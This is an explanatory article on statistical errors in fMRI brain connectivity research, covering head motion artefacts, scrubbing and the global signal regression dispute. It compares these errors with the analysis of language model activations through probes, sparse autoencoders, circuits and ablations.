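# Statistical errors in brain connectivity research and their counterparts in the analysis of language model activations

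## What brain scans and language model activations record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans the brain and tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Interpretability research studies the insides of artificial neural networks, particularly the activations of language models, which are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Researchers in both fields record thousands of units at once and look for patterns, such as a unit that responds to one kind of input, or two units whose signals rise and fall together. Some of these patterns appear by chance or for reasons unrelated to the claim at issue.

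Brain imaging researchers re-evaluated their statistics after learning that head motion, circular selection and uncorrected testing had produced some published findings. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability now needs a similar re-evaluation. Readers need to know something about what each field records to judge that argument.

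### The fMRI signal

A scanner divides the brain into a grid of small blocks, or voxels, and takes one reading from each. It repeats this about every second. Each full set of readings is called a volume, and a series of volumes gives every voxel its own signal over time. Voxel size and the time between volumes vary between studies. Hayasaka (2013), in *Functional connectivity networks with and without global signal correction*, used 120 volumes over five minutes and 15,996 voxels of 4 × 4 × 5 mm. Jin, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Is Pearson’s correlation coefficient enough for functional connectivity in fMRI?*, used scans with 2 mm voxels and a new volume every 0.72 seconds. Each reading pools many thousands of cells, since even a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres holds some 16,000 to 24,000 neurons, according to *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization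 of saccades* (2025).

The reading depends on oxygen in the blood. Active neurons use more oxygen, and within about two seconds the local blood supply delivers more than the tissue consumes. Oxygen-poor haemoglobin disturbs the magnetic field, so flushing it out slightly raises the signal, which is called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, put the typical change at 0.6 to 0.8% of the baseline. The change peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and dies away after 12 to 20 seconds, so a brief event affects several volumes. Heartbeat, head movement and breathing also change the signal. Breathing alters the carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens or narrows vessels across the whole brain.

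In a task study, a participant might tap their fingers for 30 seconds, rest for 30 seconds, and so on. Researchers then fit the same regression to every voxel separately:

$$Y = X\beta + \epsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the voxel's signal, $X$ contains the response predicted from the task's timing, along with nuisance variables such as head motion, $\beta$ contains the weights, and $\epsilon$ is the residual. Researchers call a voxel active if its task weight differs reliably from zero. In a resting-state study, the participant has no task, and researchers examine slow, spontaneous fluctuations in the signal.

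A rise in the BOLD signal does not always mean that neurons are more active. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) estimated oxygen consumption separately from the BOLD signal in 40 volunteers. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction. Statistical correction cannot fix this problem, because a researcher can correctly detect a BOLD change and still draw the wrong conclusion about neural activity.

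### Functional connectivity

Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the signals of two units over time. Its usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For two signals $x$ and $y$ over $T$ volumes, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1. Signals from the left and right motor cortex, which control movement of opposite sides of the body, correlate strongly even when a person lies still. Suppose five volumes give readings of 100, 102, 101, 99 and 98 on the left, and 201, 202, 200, 200 and 197 on the right. The deviations from the mean are 0, 2, 1, −1 and −2 on the left, and 1, 2, 0, 0 and −3 on the right. The products of the paired deviations add up to 10, and the squared deviations add up to 10 on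 the left and 14 on the right, so $r = 10/\sqrt{140} \approx 0.85$.

A correlation of 0.85 could come from a direct connection between the regions, a third region that drives both, or a few deep breaths, so the correlation alone can't show that the regions are directly connected. A variable that makes two signals correlate by affecting both is a confound.

Researchers map a whole brain by repeating the calculation for every pair of units. Hayasaka's 15,996 voxels formed nearly 128 million distinct pairs, which gave 255,856,020 coefficients with each pair counted twice.

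Pearson's coefficient is one of many ways to measure connectivity, and it detects only straight-line relationships. *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain* (Liu, Luppi and colleagues, 2025) compared 239 pairwise statistics. The restriction to straight-line relationships seems to matter little in ordinary use. When Jin and colleagues tried a measure that also detects curved relationships, its group-level map correlated at 0.94 with the Pearson map, and Pearson's coefficient was more reliable overall.

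### What researchers record from a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

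Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information between tokens, for instance from a noun to a later pronoun. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, 1,024 in all. The MLP handles each token on its own. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1)$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a longer one, often with four times as many entries, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. A neuron is one entry of the long middle vector. It has one activation per token, and it adds that activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which applies an fMRI method to language models, instead uses "neuron" for an entry of the MLP's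 output.

A recording is therefore a table of units by tokens, with token order in place of time. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) fed Llama-3.1-8B 24 passages of 2,048 tokens. They recorded one number for every head at every token, the length of the vector the head adds to the residual stream. They then correlated heads with Pearson's coefficient, as an imaging researcher would correlate brain regions. They call the analogy with the brain "methodological only", meaning that they borrow the analysis without claiming that transformers work like brains.

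Researchers also study units that they extract themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions out of a dictionary of thousands:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j, \quad \text{with most } f_j = 0$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and $f_j$ is how active that feature is on the current token. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Unlike heads and neurons, SAE features depend on choices made in training the SAE, such as its size and training text.

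### Probes, circuits and ablations

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. To build a probe that detects harmful requests, a researcher collects harmful and harmless examples, records the residual stream vector for each, and fits one weight per entry. The researcher then tests the probe on examples that were not used to fit it. High accuracy means that the activations carry information about the property, but it does not establish that the model uses that information.

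A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers say carries out a given behaviour. In the best-known example, GPT-2 Small is given sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which it tends to continue with "Mary". Researchers have traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they group into seven classes by role. The claim can be tested by removing heads, since the behaviour should persist without most of the others and fail without these 26.

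An ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, or with the component's average over many texts, to see what changes in the output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that routes each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. They zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, and the loss, which measures how far off the model's predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that masking certain networks, which typically contained under 2% of the neurons, badly damaged performance. The experiments used different models and different senses of "neuron", but both indicate that the number of units removed is a poor predictor of the damage.

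### Neurons or features

Researchers disagree about which unit to analyse. In 2023 Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* argued against using individual neurons, citing one that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If so, a single neuron responds to a mix of concepts, and researchers need something like an SAE to separate them.

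Several papers reopened the question in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they traced circuits directly in neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He offers the estimate as a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

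A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron's inputs seem unrelated because it fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the token "John" each time.

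Sceptics answered within days. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

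Much of this evidence is compatible, because the papers measure different things. A neuron can have one readable effect and still fire on unrelated texts, and a model made of readable neurons can still need 286,000 of them for one token. Readable neurons are also not the best tool for every task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For now, researchers who make a statistical claim about "units" in a language model have to specify which units they mean.

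### Testing a result against chance

Suppose a researcher suspects that a neuron responds to French. Its activations are 9, 7, 6 and 4 on four French sentences, and 5, 3, 2 and 1 on four English ones. The means are 6.5 and 2.75, a difference of 3.75.

The null hypothesis is that the claimed effect is absent, which here means that language makes no difference to this neuron. In that case the labels are arbitrary, and all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight readings "French" were equally likely. A permutation test calculates the difference for each of them (or, with more data, for a large random sample). Only the real labelling and the one that swaps the 4 and the 5 give a difference of at least 3.75. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Here it is 2/70, or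 about 0.029.

A researcher with no prior reason to expect French rather than English must also count the two labellings that give an equally large difference in the other direction, which raises p to 4/70, about 0.057. This is above the customary threshold of 0.05, so the neuron no longer passes.

A false positive is a result that passes the threshold even though the null hypothesis is true. With a threshold of 0.05, a valid test produces false positives in at most 5% of cases where the null hypothesis is true. Whether the test is valid depends on how the labels are shuffled. If all the French sentences came from recipes and all the English ones from court rulings, shuffling the labels would show that the groups differ, but not that language is the reason.

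Effect size is how large the difference is. In the example it is 3.75, or about two standard deviations of the readings within each group. The distinction between effect size and p-value matters most when there is a lot of data. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads come in groups of four that share some weights, and Li and colleagues tested whether heads in a group resemble one another. The average strength of correlation between heads was 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups of the same layer. They also measured how similar the heads' incoming connections were along one of three pathways, where 1 means identical, and found 0.981 within groups and 0.958 between. Correlations were about twice as strong within groups, while connections were only slightly more similar, but both differences had a p-value of about 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles can give.

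### How the two kinds of data compare

| | fMRI | Language model activations |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Tens of thousands of voxels | Hundreds or thousands of heads; many more neurons or SAE features |
| Labelled conditions | Few, such as task and rest | Few, such as harmful and harmless |
| Dependence between units | Strong: common blood supply, breathing and head motion | Strong: heads in a layer read the same residual stream |
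| What a reading is | A delayed, noisy sign of neural activity | The exact number the model computes with |
| Repetition | The same person is in a different state at the next scan | The same weights and text give the same activations, apart from rounding |
| Alteration | Coarse | Any unit, to any value |
| Untrained copy | None | The same architecture with random weights |

In the lower half of the table, language model researchers have a large advantage. They can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, as Anthropic pointed out in 2023. Brain researchers can also intervene to some extent. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* (2026), for example, combines scanning with magnetic stimulation of the brain. But a magnetic pulse affects a patch of cortex and whatever connects to it,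 and researchers cannot restore the brain to its earlier state and run the same moment again without the pulse.

Researchers can read a language model's activations exactly, but only on a sample of text that they chose. For example, they might record exact activations on eight French sentences. A claim about how the model processes French would also cover all the other French text it might be given.

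## Head motion and shared signals in brain connectivity studies

Imaging researchers had long known that breathing and head motion can make unconnected regions correlate, but they learned only around 2012 that movements of a fraction of a millimetre were enough to change their results.

### Correlation from a common cause

Suppose that each region's signal is the sum of something that all regions share and something of its own:

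$$x_i = s + e_i$$

The shared signal $s$ has variance $c$. Each region's own signal $e_i$ has variance 1 and is independent of $s$ and of every other region's signal, so no region influences any other. The covariance between two regions comes entirely from $s$ and equals $c$, while the variance of each region is $1 + c$. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+c}\,\sqrt{1+c}} = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

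If a signal shared by two unconnected regions has $c$ times the variance of each region's own signal, the correlation between the regions is $c/(1+c)$, which is 0.2 for $c = 0.25$ and 0.5 for $c = 1$. Estimates from short recordings scatter around this value, more widely if the signals change slowly. A longer recording only brings the estimate closer to $c/(1+c)$, and a significance test does not help either, because the correlation really is above zero.

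By the same formula, head motion produces false differences between groups that move by different amounts, even when their connections are the same. If $c$ is 0.25 in adults and 0.5 in children because children move more, every pair of regions correlates at 0.2 in adults and 0.33 in children.

The same head movement can strengthen correlations between nearby regions and weaken those between distant ones, because motion rarely affects all regions alike. Suppose two regions share a signal of variance 1 and each has independent noise of variance 1, so their correlation is 0.5. Motion then adds a disturbance of variance 1 to each region. If the regions are neighbours and pick up the same disturbance, their correlation rises to $(1+1)/(1+1+1) \approx 0.67$. If they are far apart and pick up independent disturbances, it falls to $1/(1+1+1) \approx 0.33$.

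### The discovery in 2012

Researchers had known since the 1990s that head motion affects task studies. In *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact*, Ciric, Wolf and colleagues (2016) note that 16 years passed before anyone explored its effect on functional connectivity. Then three groups published on it at nearly the same time.

One group, at Washington University in St. Louis, found the problem in its own work. It had reported a dramatic change in connectivity as children grow up, part of a wider pattern in which short-range connections weaken and long-range ones strengthen. The Transmitter's *Movement during brain scans may lead to spurious patterns* reports that when a team member limited a later analysis to participants who had kept very still, the children's patterns looked much like the adults'. Another colleague noticed that small movements could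 produce large spikes or dips in the signal. When the group reanalysed several of its studies with a correction for motion, the developmental pattern usually disappeared. Steve Petersen, who led the work, said that his favorite result of the last five years was an artifact.

Power, Barnes and colleagues (2012), in *Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks*, found that head motion lowered many long-distance correlations and raised many short-distance ones in healthy children, adolescents and adults. These effects remained after they realigned the volumes and regressed out the estimated movements, which was the usual treatment at the time.

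The largest of the early samples came from Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital. In *The influence of head motion on intrinsic functional connectivity MRI*, Van Dijk, Sabuncu and Buckner (2012) sorted 1,000 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 into ten groups of 100 by how much their heads moved. The average movement from one volume to the next was 0.027 mm in the stillest group and 0.100 mm in the group that moved most. People who moved more had weaker correlations within the default network, a set of widely separated regions that are most active when a person has no task ($r = -0.18$ between motion and connectivity). They had slightly stronger correlations between nearby voxels ($r = 0.09$).

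The two middle groups moved almost the same amount on average, 0.044 and 0.048 mm, and were alike in age and sex. Yet the map of differences between them resembled the default network. A researcher who obtained this map by comparing patients with controls could easily have mistaken it for an effect of the disease.

Van Dijk and colleagues suspected that movement blurs the image. Blurring mixes the signals of neighbouring voxels, which makes them more alike, and dilutes the signal that a region shares with distant regions. The left and right motor cortex are far apart, but their correlation rose with motion, perhaps because the two sides of the head move symmetrically. This was a problem for studies that had used this pair as a control, because a researcher who saw a drop in the default network but not between the motor regions would have ruled out motion as the explanation.

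Head motion also behaved like a stable trait. Among 42 people scanned on two days, those who moved more the first time tended to move more the second time ($r = 0.57$). A stable trait is a more serious confound than random motion because it can correlate with age, diagnosis, personality or genes. A larger sample does not remove this confound and may even make it worse, as Van Dijk and colleagues pointed out, because other differences between the groups average out while a small systematic difference in motion remains.

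These results did not invalidate functional connectivity as a measure. A correlation of −0.18 means that motion accounted for about 3% of the variation in default network connectivity between people. People's connectivity estimates were also about as consistent from one day to the next after the researchers regressed out motion as they were before.

Correcting for head motion weakened some published findings about development and ageing more than others. Satterthwaite and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of in-scanner head motion on multiple measures*, found that connectivity within networks still increased with age in young people after controlling for motion, but much less strongly than before. Van Dijk and colleagues reanalysed a study from their own laboratory that had reported weaker long-range connectivity in older adults. With motion removed, the correlation between age and connectivity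 fell from 0.71 to 0.54, so most of the effect remained. Researchers also began to doubt claims about autism, because the reported pattern of strong short-range and weak long-range connections matched the one that motion produces, and because autistic participants tend to move more in the scanner.

### Framewise displacement and scrubbing

Before any other correction, software shifts and rotates each volume to line it up with a reference volume. This yields six numbers per volume, three for position and three for rotation. Realignment puts the voxels back in place but cannot remove the disturbance that movement caused in the signal.

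The simplest further step is confound regression. The researcher fits the regression from the task study, $Y = X\beta + \epsilon$, with the six motion estimates as the columns of $X$, and keeps the residual $\epsilon$ as the cleaned signal. Many laboratories add each estimate's rate of change and the squares of all these terms, which makes 24 regressors. Adding the average signals from white matter, the fluid around the brain and the whole brain, expanded in the same way, makes 36. Each regressor uses up a degree of freedom, which is one of the independent values available for estimation. In a scan with 120 usable volumes, 36 regressors use up nearly a third of the degrees of freedom.

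Regression works only as far as the disturbance follows the motion estimates in a regular way. Scrubbing removes the affected volumes altogether. It relies on framewise displacement (FD), which sums the head's movements since the previous volume:

$$FD_t = |\Delta x_t| + |\Delta y_t| + |\Delta z_t| + |\Delta \alpha_t| + |\Delta \beta_t| + |\Delta \gamma_t|$$

The first three terms are shifts in millimetres. The last three are rotations, which the researcher converts to millimetres by calculating how far each would move a point on the surface of a sphere with a radius of 50 mm, roughly the size of a head. Suppose the head shifts by 0.04, 0.03 and 0.08 mm along the three axes and nods by 0.1 degrees. The nod adds $50 \times 0.1 \times \pi/180 \approx 0.09$ mm, so $FD$ is about 0.24 mm.

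The researcher then deletes every volume whose displacement exceeds a threshold, often 0.2 or 0.5 mm, and computes the correlations from the rest. In the original version, the software deleted a volume only if it showed both a movement and a sudden change in image intensity. A related method, spike regression, keeps the volume in the series but adds a regressor equal to 1 at that volume and 0 elsewhere. This has the same effect on the correlations as deleting the volume.

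Scrubbing removes data, up to a quarter of a scan in the first report, and it removes the most from people who move the most. If autistic children lose more volumes than comparison children, their correlations are computed from less data and are noisier. The Transmitter quotes Randy Buckner, one of the Harvard researchers, worrying that the correction might itself introduce a bias. Scrubbing also leaves gaps, which rule out analyses that need an unbroken series, such as a breakdown of the signal by frequency.

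### How well the corrections work

Many new correction methods appeared after 2012, and their inventors tended to report whichever measure favored their own method. Ciric and colleagues therefore ran 12 correction pipelines on data from the same 193 young adults. They had already excluded anyone who moved a lot, so they were testing how well the pipelines corrected for very small movements.

Their main measure was the correlation, across people, between how much a person moves and how strong each connection appears. If a correction has worked, the correlation should be near zero for every connection. They also checked whether the remaining effect of motion depended on the distance between regions, and counted the degrees of freedom each pipeline used.

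No pipeline performed best on every measure. Those that removed the brain-wide average signal (global signal regression) left the weakest relationship between motion and connectivity, but exposed an effect of motion that varied with the distance between brain regions. Pipelines that deleted or neutralised individual volumes reduced both problems but used up additional degrees of freedom.

Wang, Meisler and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous evaluation of denoising strategies in resting-state fMRI connectivity*, repeated the comparison with fMRIPrep, a widely used program for preparing scans, and Nilearn, a software library for analysing them. They tested nine corrections against a minimal baseline in two public datasets, one mostly of children and one of adults, some with psychiatric diagnoses. The table gives their results for five of the corrections. CompCor regresses out the main patterns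 of signal variation in white matter, which contains no neuron cell bodies, and in cerebrospinal fluid. ICA-AROMA splits the scan into components and removes those that look like motion.

| Correction | Remaining link between motion and connectivity | Remaining effect of distance | Average cost per scan (children's dataset / adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression of motion, tissue and global signals | Good overall, never the lowest | Reduced | 27 regressors in both |
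| Scrubbing at 0.5 mm | Lowest in the children's dataset | Reduced | 9 of 168 / 3 of 152 volumes, plus regressors |
| Scrubbing at 0.2 mm | Second lowest in both | Lowest in both | 53 of 168 / 29 of 152 volumes, plus regressors |
| CompCor, enough components for half the variance | Lowest in the adults | Reduced | 43 / 48 regressors, plus those for motion |
| ICA-AROMA | Close to the baseline in the children's dataset | Second lowest in both | 21 / 16 regressors |

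For datasets with a lot of motion, Wang and colleagues recommend scrubbing at the lenient threshold of 0.5 mm. For analyses that need a continuous series, they recommend regressing out motion, tissue and global signals. Global signal regression did not help as consistently as the earlier benchmark would suggest. In the children's dataset, the pipelines that included it left slightly more motion behind than the same pipelines without it.

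Some rankings changed between two releases of the same software. In the newer release, ICA-AROMA did worse than the baseline on the main measure in the children's dataset. Results for the adult dataset also changed, probably because the developers had fixed a bug that affected it. A laboratory that chose its method from a published ranking could therefore find that the ranking didn't hold for its version of the software.

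A more basic problem with these scores is that a method that replaced every scan with random numbers would score best, because it would leave no relationship between motion and connectivity. Wang and colleagues tried to guard against this by measuring modularity, the degree to which a network divides into distinct communities, which a good correction should preserve. But global signal regression raised modularity and made it vary less between people, and they concluded that modularity's correlation with motion was probably a poor test. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about the participants who most need a correction. Wang and colleagues had to exclude 71 of the 122 children for moving too much before comparing the methods.

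### What remains after correction

A researcher studying one trait needs to know whether motion has distorted the result for that trait, and an average over all connections cannot show this. Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Data quality influences observed links*, found that connectivity differed between a person's high-motion and low-motion days in much the same way as it differed between people who move a lot and people who move little. Motion could therefore create a false link between brain and behaviour.

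In *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations*, Kay, Montez and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a test called SHAMAN (Split Half Analysis of Motion Associated Networks). They divide each person's scan into the half of the volumes with more motion and the half with less, compute the connectivity in each half, and subtract one from the other. They then test whether this difference varies with the trait across people. Body weight does not change during a scan, so a real effect of weight should be the same in both halves and cancel out. Whatever remains depends on motion. If it is in the same direction as the reported effect, motion has inflated the effect, and if it is in the opposite direction, motion has hidden part of it. They compute the p-value with a permutation test.

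They applied the test to 45 traits in 7,270 children from a large American study of adolescent development. The data had already gone through the study's standard cleaning, which includes global signal regression. Motion significantly inflated the apparent effects of 19 traits and masked part of the effects of 17, and some traits showed both problems. After scrubbing at 0.2 mm, only one trait, height, still had a significantly inflated effect. Chance would produce about two significant results in 45 tests at a threshold of 0.05, so scrubbing seems to have removed the inflation almost completely.

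It did not reduce the number of masked effects, which stayed at 17. A threshold of 0.1 mm reduced them to nine, but it also left 2,712 children with too little data to include. Boys moved more than girls on average, so these exclusions changed the sample from majority boys to majority girls, and it no longer resembled the one the study had recruited.

Researchers commonly check whether the trait correlates with motion, but in these data the strength of that correlation did not predict which effects motion had inflated ($r = -0.05$). SHAMAN produced no false positives when Kay and colleagues used the children's randomly assigned ID numbers as a trait. But it needs very large samples. With 5,000 participants, it detected the known distortion for body mass index 88% of the time and the distortion for a reasoning test only 55% of the time, so a negative result in a study of 100 people is weak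 evidence that motion had no effect. It also cannot separate an artefact from brain activity that accompanies movement. Researchers have begun to use it as a routine check, for instance in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*.

The fMRI signal can drift even when the head stays still. In *Brain-wide functional connectivity artifactually inflates throughout functional magnetic resonance imaging scans*, Korponay and colleagues (2024) found that connectivity estimates rise during a scan, both at rest and during tasks, and faster in some parts of the brain than in others. They traced the rise to a slow oscillation in blood flow that does not come from neurons. AuntMinnie's *Patient sleepiness during fMRI distorts results* explains that people's breathing and heart rate change as they grow relaxed and sleepy in the scanner, and that these changes alter the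 oxygen in their blood.

In the model above, this means $c$ grows with time. If it goes from 0.25 to 0.5 over a scan, the correlation between two unconnected regions goes from 0.2 to 0.33, and researchers who compare the end of the scan with the beginning will conclude that the task, the drug or the training strengthened the connection. According to McLean Hospital's *Researchers Discover a Significant Problem in Brain Imaging, Identify Fix*, the team eliminated the false increases with a method called RIPTiDe, which estimates and removes the blood-flow signal. One of the study's senior authors developed the method.

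Removing motion and physiological signals need not erase the differences between people's brains. *Physiological and motion signatures in static and time-varying functional connectivity* reports that motion, heart rate and breathing each created artificial connectivity within particular networks. These artefacts differed enough between people to help identify individuals from their scans. But identification improved when the researchers removed the artefacts, which suggests that people also differ in their neural connectivity.

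### Global signal regression and forced negative correlations

An obvious way to remove a shared signal is to average over the whole brain and regress that average out of every voxel. In the model $x_i = s + e_i$ with thousands of regions, the regions' own signals $e_i$ nearly cancel in the average, which leaves something close to $s$. Regressing it out reduces the correlation between unconnected regions from $c/(1+c)$ to almost exactly zero, the correct value.

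The trouble is that the average contains the regions' own signals too, and subtracting it ties them to one another. Let $y_i(t)$ be the signal of region $i$ at volume $t$, with a mean of zero over time, and let there be $M$ regions. The global signal is

$$g(t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i(t)$$

Regression finds a weight $\beta_i$ for each region and keeps the residual $z_i$:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\sum_t y_i(t)\,g(t)}{\sum_t g(t)^2}, \qquad z_i(t) = y_i(t) - \beta_i\,g(t)$$

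Add up the weights over all regions. The sum of the $y_i$ is $Mg$ by definition, so the numerators add up to $M\sum_t g(t)^2$ and the weights add up to $M$. The residuals at any moment therefore add up to

$$\sum_i z_i(t) = M g(t) - M g(t) = 0$$

The covariance of anything with a constant is zero, so the covariance of $z_i$ with the sum of all residuals must be zero. Written out, this is

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j) = 0$$

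Because a variance cannot be negative, every region that still has signal after the regression must have a negative covariance with at least one other region, whatever the data looked like beforehand. The proof doesn't depend on any fact about brains, so it would also hold for the attention heads of a transformer.

If three independent signals each have variance 1, the regression weight on their mean is 1 for each signal, and the first residual is $\frac{2}{3}y_1 - \frac{1}{3}y_2 - \frac{1}{3}y_3$. Its variance is $\frac{4}{9} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{9} = \frac{2}{3}$, and its covariance with the second residual is $-\frac{2}{9} - \frac{2}{9} + \frac{1}{9} = -\frac{1}{3}$. The correlation between any two residuals is therefore $-\frac{1}{3} \div \frac{2}{3} = -0.5$, even though the original signals were independent.

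With $M$ independent signals of equal variance, the forced correlation is $-1/(M-1)$, which for 1,880 regions is a negligible −0.0005. But brain regions form large networks, and a network whose regions fluctuate together behaves more like a single signal. If a brain consisted of two equally large, unrelated networks, each with one signal throughout, the residuals would be $(a-b)/2$ and $(b-a)/2$, which correlate at exactly −1. How much the regression distorts real data therefore depends on how the brain is organised, which is what researchers want to find out.

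### The dispute over the method

The argument over global signal regression began with a well-known 2005 study that used it. The study reported that the resting brain divides into two opposed systems, the default network and a network that becomes active during tasks, whose signals correlate negatively. Four years later, Murphy and colleagues showed that the regression makes negative correlations unavoidable and concluded that researchers should not use it. Fox and colleagues confirmed the mathematics that same year, but found features of the opposed networks that the regression could not explain and recommended the method.

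Supporters of global signal regression have evidence beyond the motion benchmarks. The proof shows that some negative correlations must appear after the regression, but it doesn't determine where, or imply that they should appear in the same place in different people. *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (Murphy and Fox, 2017) lists studies that found negative correlations without the regression, for instance after correcting for heartbeat and breathing, or after participants had taken caffeine. In awake rats, two connected brain areas were negatively correlated with or without the regression, and under anaesthesia the negative correlation was absent even with the regression. Global signal regression has also made functional connectivity match the brain's anatomical wiring more closely, although at least one study got a better match with an alternative method.

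However, recordings from monkeys show that electrical activity at a single site in the cortex correlates with the fMRI signal across nearly the entire cortex. The global signal therefore contains neural activity as well as noise, and regressing it out removes both.

The strongest objections to global signal regression concern comparisons between groups. Saad and colleagues simulated two groups that differed in a single connection and found that, after the regression, the groups differed everywhere. A calculation with three regions gives the same result. The regions are independent in group A, and group B differs only in that the first two correlate at 0.5.

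| Pair of regions | Group A before | Group B before | Group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.14 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.65 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.65 |

Before the regression, group B has one stronger connection. Afterwards it also has two weaker ones, both to a third region that is the same in both groups. The first two regions contribute more to the average in group B because their signals are more strongly correlated there, so the regression removes more from them. A researcher who saw only the last two columns could not tell which of the three differences was real.

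Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013), in *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, looked for this effect in scans of 31 autistic participants and 29 controls. They computed correlations between 1,880 regions, about 1.77 million pairs, and processed the data in four ways. In their preferred version, which used recordings of heartbeat and breathing, 5.7% of pairs had significantly stronger correlations in the controls and 1.0% in the autistic group. With global signal regression, the figures were 3.2% in the controls and 3.8% in the autistic group. A researcher could have concluded that autism involves weaker or slightly stronger connectivity, depending on one processing step.

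The reversal is less clear than it sounds. The two versions differ in more than global signal regression, because only the preferred one used the physiological recordings. A fair comparison uses the basic pipeline, which differs from the other version only in global signal regression and gave shares of 1.9% and 1.6%. On that comparison, a slight advantage for the controls turned into a slight advantage for the autistic group. The threshold was also not corrected for multiple comparisons, and a two-sided test at 0.05 would on average put 2.5% of pairs on each side by chance.

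Their evidence that the regression rearranges the data is more solid. If it merely shifted all correlations down by the same amount, the strongest connections would stay the strongest. Gotts and colleagues ranked all the pairs by strength and found that the rankings from the three other pipelines agreed almost perfectly, with rank correlations above 0.98, but agreed with the ranking after global signal regression at only about 0.7. They could also predict the altered correlations from the original ones. If $P$ is the covariance matrix before the regression and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the covariance matrix afterwards is

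$$Q = P - \frac{P\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}P}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}P\,\mathbf{1}}$$

This formula depends only on $P$. Applied to the 1,880 regions, it accounted for about 95% of the variation in the actual correlations. Multiplying both sides by $\mathbf{1}$ gives $Q\mathbf{1} = 0$, which is the proof above in matrix form.

For studies without physiological recordings, they instead suggest leaving each person's signals unchanged, computing that person's average correlation over the whole brain, and including this average as a covariate when comparing the groups. In the autism data, this gave results close to those of the preferred pipeline. However, if the groups really do differ in their overall level of connectivity, a careless adjustment will remove part of that difference.

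### The 2017 consensus

Kevin Murphy and Michael Fox took opposite sides on global signal regression in 2009, but wrote a paper about it together in 2017. They agree that the method forces each person's values to average zero, and that in simulations it can create negative correlations that were not in the original data. They also agree that this constraint does not determine the spatial pattern of the values or guarantee a significant negative correlation across a group. Both accept that the global signal mixes neural activity with noise, and they advise care when comparing groups that differ in noise or network structure.

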